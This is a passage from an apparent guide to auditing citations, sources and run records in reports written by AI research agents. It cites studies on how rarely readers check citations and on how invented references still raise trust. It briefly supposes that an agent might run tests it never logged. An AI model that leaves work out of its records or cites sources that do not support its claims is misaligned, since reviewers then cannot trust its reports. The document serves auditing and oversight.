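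The standard doesn't appear to have been tested in practice. Rasheed and colleagues apply it to one constructed example with four sources and three claims, and they explain its soundness score of 0.25 in two ways. The first explanation, that one in four citation pairs is valid, fits their formula. The second, that one in four claims has a complete path, describes coverage instead and doesn't fit an example with only three claims. *Agon* (2026), which describes a later research system, cites the standard as a diagnostic framework. Until someone measures real agents and shows that better scores help reviewers find errors, the four measures are more useful as a list of things to check than as a pass mark.

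### How often readers check citations

Most readers of an AI-generated answer don't check its citations, but the citations still make them trust it more. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Each person saw zero, one or five citations per answer. For some people the citations were search results relevant to the answer, and for others they came at random from earlier participants' questions.

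People checked the citations on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8 per cent. Moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address counted as a check, so people probably read a source for a smaller share of answers. Citations raised trust even when they were random, though relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised it no more than one. People gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked, but they may have checked the answers they already doubted, so checking may not have reduced their trust.

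A larger experiment also found that irrelevant or broken references can raise trust. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 people in the United States answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Some people saw answers with references, and a random share of those references were invalid or invented. References raised trust slightly, by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale, and whether they were valid made no significant difference. People who saw references also clicked more and spent longer on the results, so references do encourage some checking.

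Both experiments tested the general public on short answers. Researchers responsible for a text might be more careful. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 scientists and engineers at NASA, who each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration. They had ordinary links to source text for one draft and the PaperTrail tool for the other. The tool splits an answer into claims, matches them with evidence from the papers, and marks unsupported claims and omissions.

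With PaperTrail, participants' average trust in the language model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7, but they did not edit the draft significantly more. Their final texts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary links, on a scale where 1 means no edits. They also found PaperTrail harder to use. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that time pressure and the effort of learning a new interface left participants little capacity to act on their doubts.

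This suggests that a sceptical reviewer may not be a thorough one. But the study measured how many words people changed, not how many errors they corrected, and a good correction may change only one word. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some for rushing through without using the tools. Such exclusions are normal when testing an interface, but they removed some of the people who behaved most like hurried readers.

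### Whether highlights shorten checking

A link to a highlighted passage should save readers time. In one experiment highlights did save time, but they also made readers worse at spotting errors. In *HoT* (2025), a language model marks the facts in a question and the places where its answer uses them. In the paper's test, 63 students each judged whether ten answers to arithmetic and reading problems were correct, with at most two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong.

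| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Correct answers that students accepted | 79% | 84% |
| Wrong answers that students rejected | 72% | 55% |

Suppose the same rates applied to a report with 400 links, of which 40 were unsupported. Highlights would raise the number of correct verdicts from about 313 to 326, because most of the links are supported. But the reader would accept about 18 of the unsupported links instead of 11, and finding those links is the purpose of an audit. The rates could well differ for scientists reading papers, so this example only illustrates the risk.

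There is less evidence on passages from longer documents. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports a study in which eight people checked a model's answers with and without supporting passages. When the passage was missing or inadequate, they often searched by keyword instead. A precise passage would have made those searches unnecessary, but a study of eight people is too small to show how much time that saves.

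Ordinary citations also don't show which claims are doubtful. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) makes this point about ChatGPT and NotebookLM, and proposes directing readers to the parts of a summary most likely to be wrong. Such a tool could help a reviewer decide what to check first, but the reviewer would still need to check a random sample to find errors the tool missed.

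Before opening a source, a reviewer can write down what it would have to show to support the claim, so as not to be swayed by the highlight. For the grain-filling sentence, that might be "wheat in general, in fields, on moderately warm nights". The reviewer then reads the highlighted passage and the paragraphs around it, looking for differences from what they wrote. This takes longer than glancing at the highlight, so it is best kept for the claims the conclusion depends on.

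### Papers, pages, data and records that a reviewer can't open

If a cited paper is paywalled, the reviewer can look for a free manuscript or ask the report's authors for the passage the model received. A manuscript may differ from the published paper, so the reviewer should note which version they read.

**Changed web pages.** Web pages can change after a run, so an archived copy from close to the run's date is better evidence of what the agent read than today's page. Rasheed and colleagues propose that the agent save an excerpt and a timestamp with every source. A reviewer can then check whether the agent represented the page correctly at the time, and separately whether the page still supports the claim.

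**Private data.** If the wheat trials belong to a seed company, an outside reviewer may not be allowed to see them. The reviewer can still confirm that a slope of −0.0419 converts to a loss of 4.1 per cent, but this doesn't show that the slope is right. Someone with access to the data can re-run the script. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (2026), an audit of one company's AI software, also distinguishes verifying a calculation from reproducing the experiment behind it.

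**Expired run records.** Logs and temporary files may be gone by the time a reviewer asks for them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) recommends calling a claim "undecidable" when a required record is missing, and naming that record. The recommendation concerns claims about what an agent did, such as which emails it sent, but it works equally well for research reports. It matters most for claims about a whole run. For example, to confirm that the agent tested only four hypotheses, a reviewer needs evidence that the log is complete, because the agent may have run other tests that weren't recorded.

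Links that the reviewer can't check need their own category. Suppose 10 of the 60 sampled links had led to papers behind a paywall, and 45 of the other 50 had supported their claims. Reporting 90 per cent would assume that the paywalled links supported their claims at the same rate as the others. If none of them did, the rate would be 45/60, or 75 per cent, and if all of them did, it would be 55/60, or 92 per cent. The reviewer should report this range, which doesn't include the uncertainty from sampling.

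### What to ask the authors for

Many of these obstacles are easier to deal with if the reviewer or editor asks for the records before the review begins. Ding and colleagues, in their survey of 24 research systems, looked for six things that a reviewer can inspect:

- the code
- the random seeds
- the execution traces
- the rule for choosing which results to report
- the method for checking that an idea is new
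- the points at which people intervened

Only 38 per cent of the systems had a reported method for checking novelty. For a research report, an editor should also ask for the retrieved passages and for the final data files or their fingerprints.

A complete set of records can still be misleading if someone has edited it. Wang and colleagues found few reports of systems protecting their traces against changes. One simple precaution is to send a fingerprint of the whole run folder to a third party, such as the journal, on the day the run ends. If the authors later supply the folder, the editor can recalculate the fingerprint to check whether anything has changed since it was sent. This would not reveal earlier changes, so the agent's software should send the fingerprint automatically, before anyone has selected the results.
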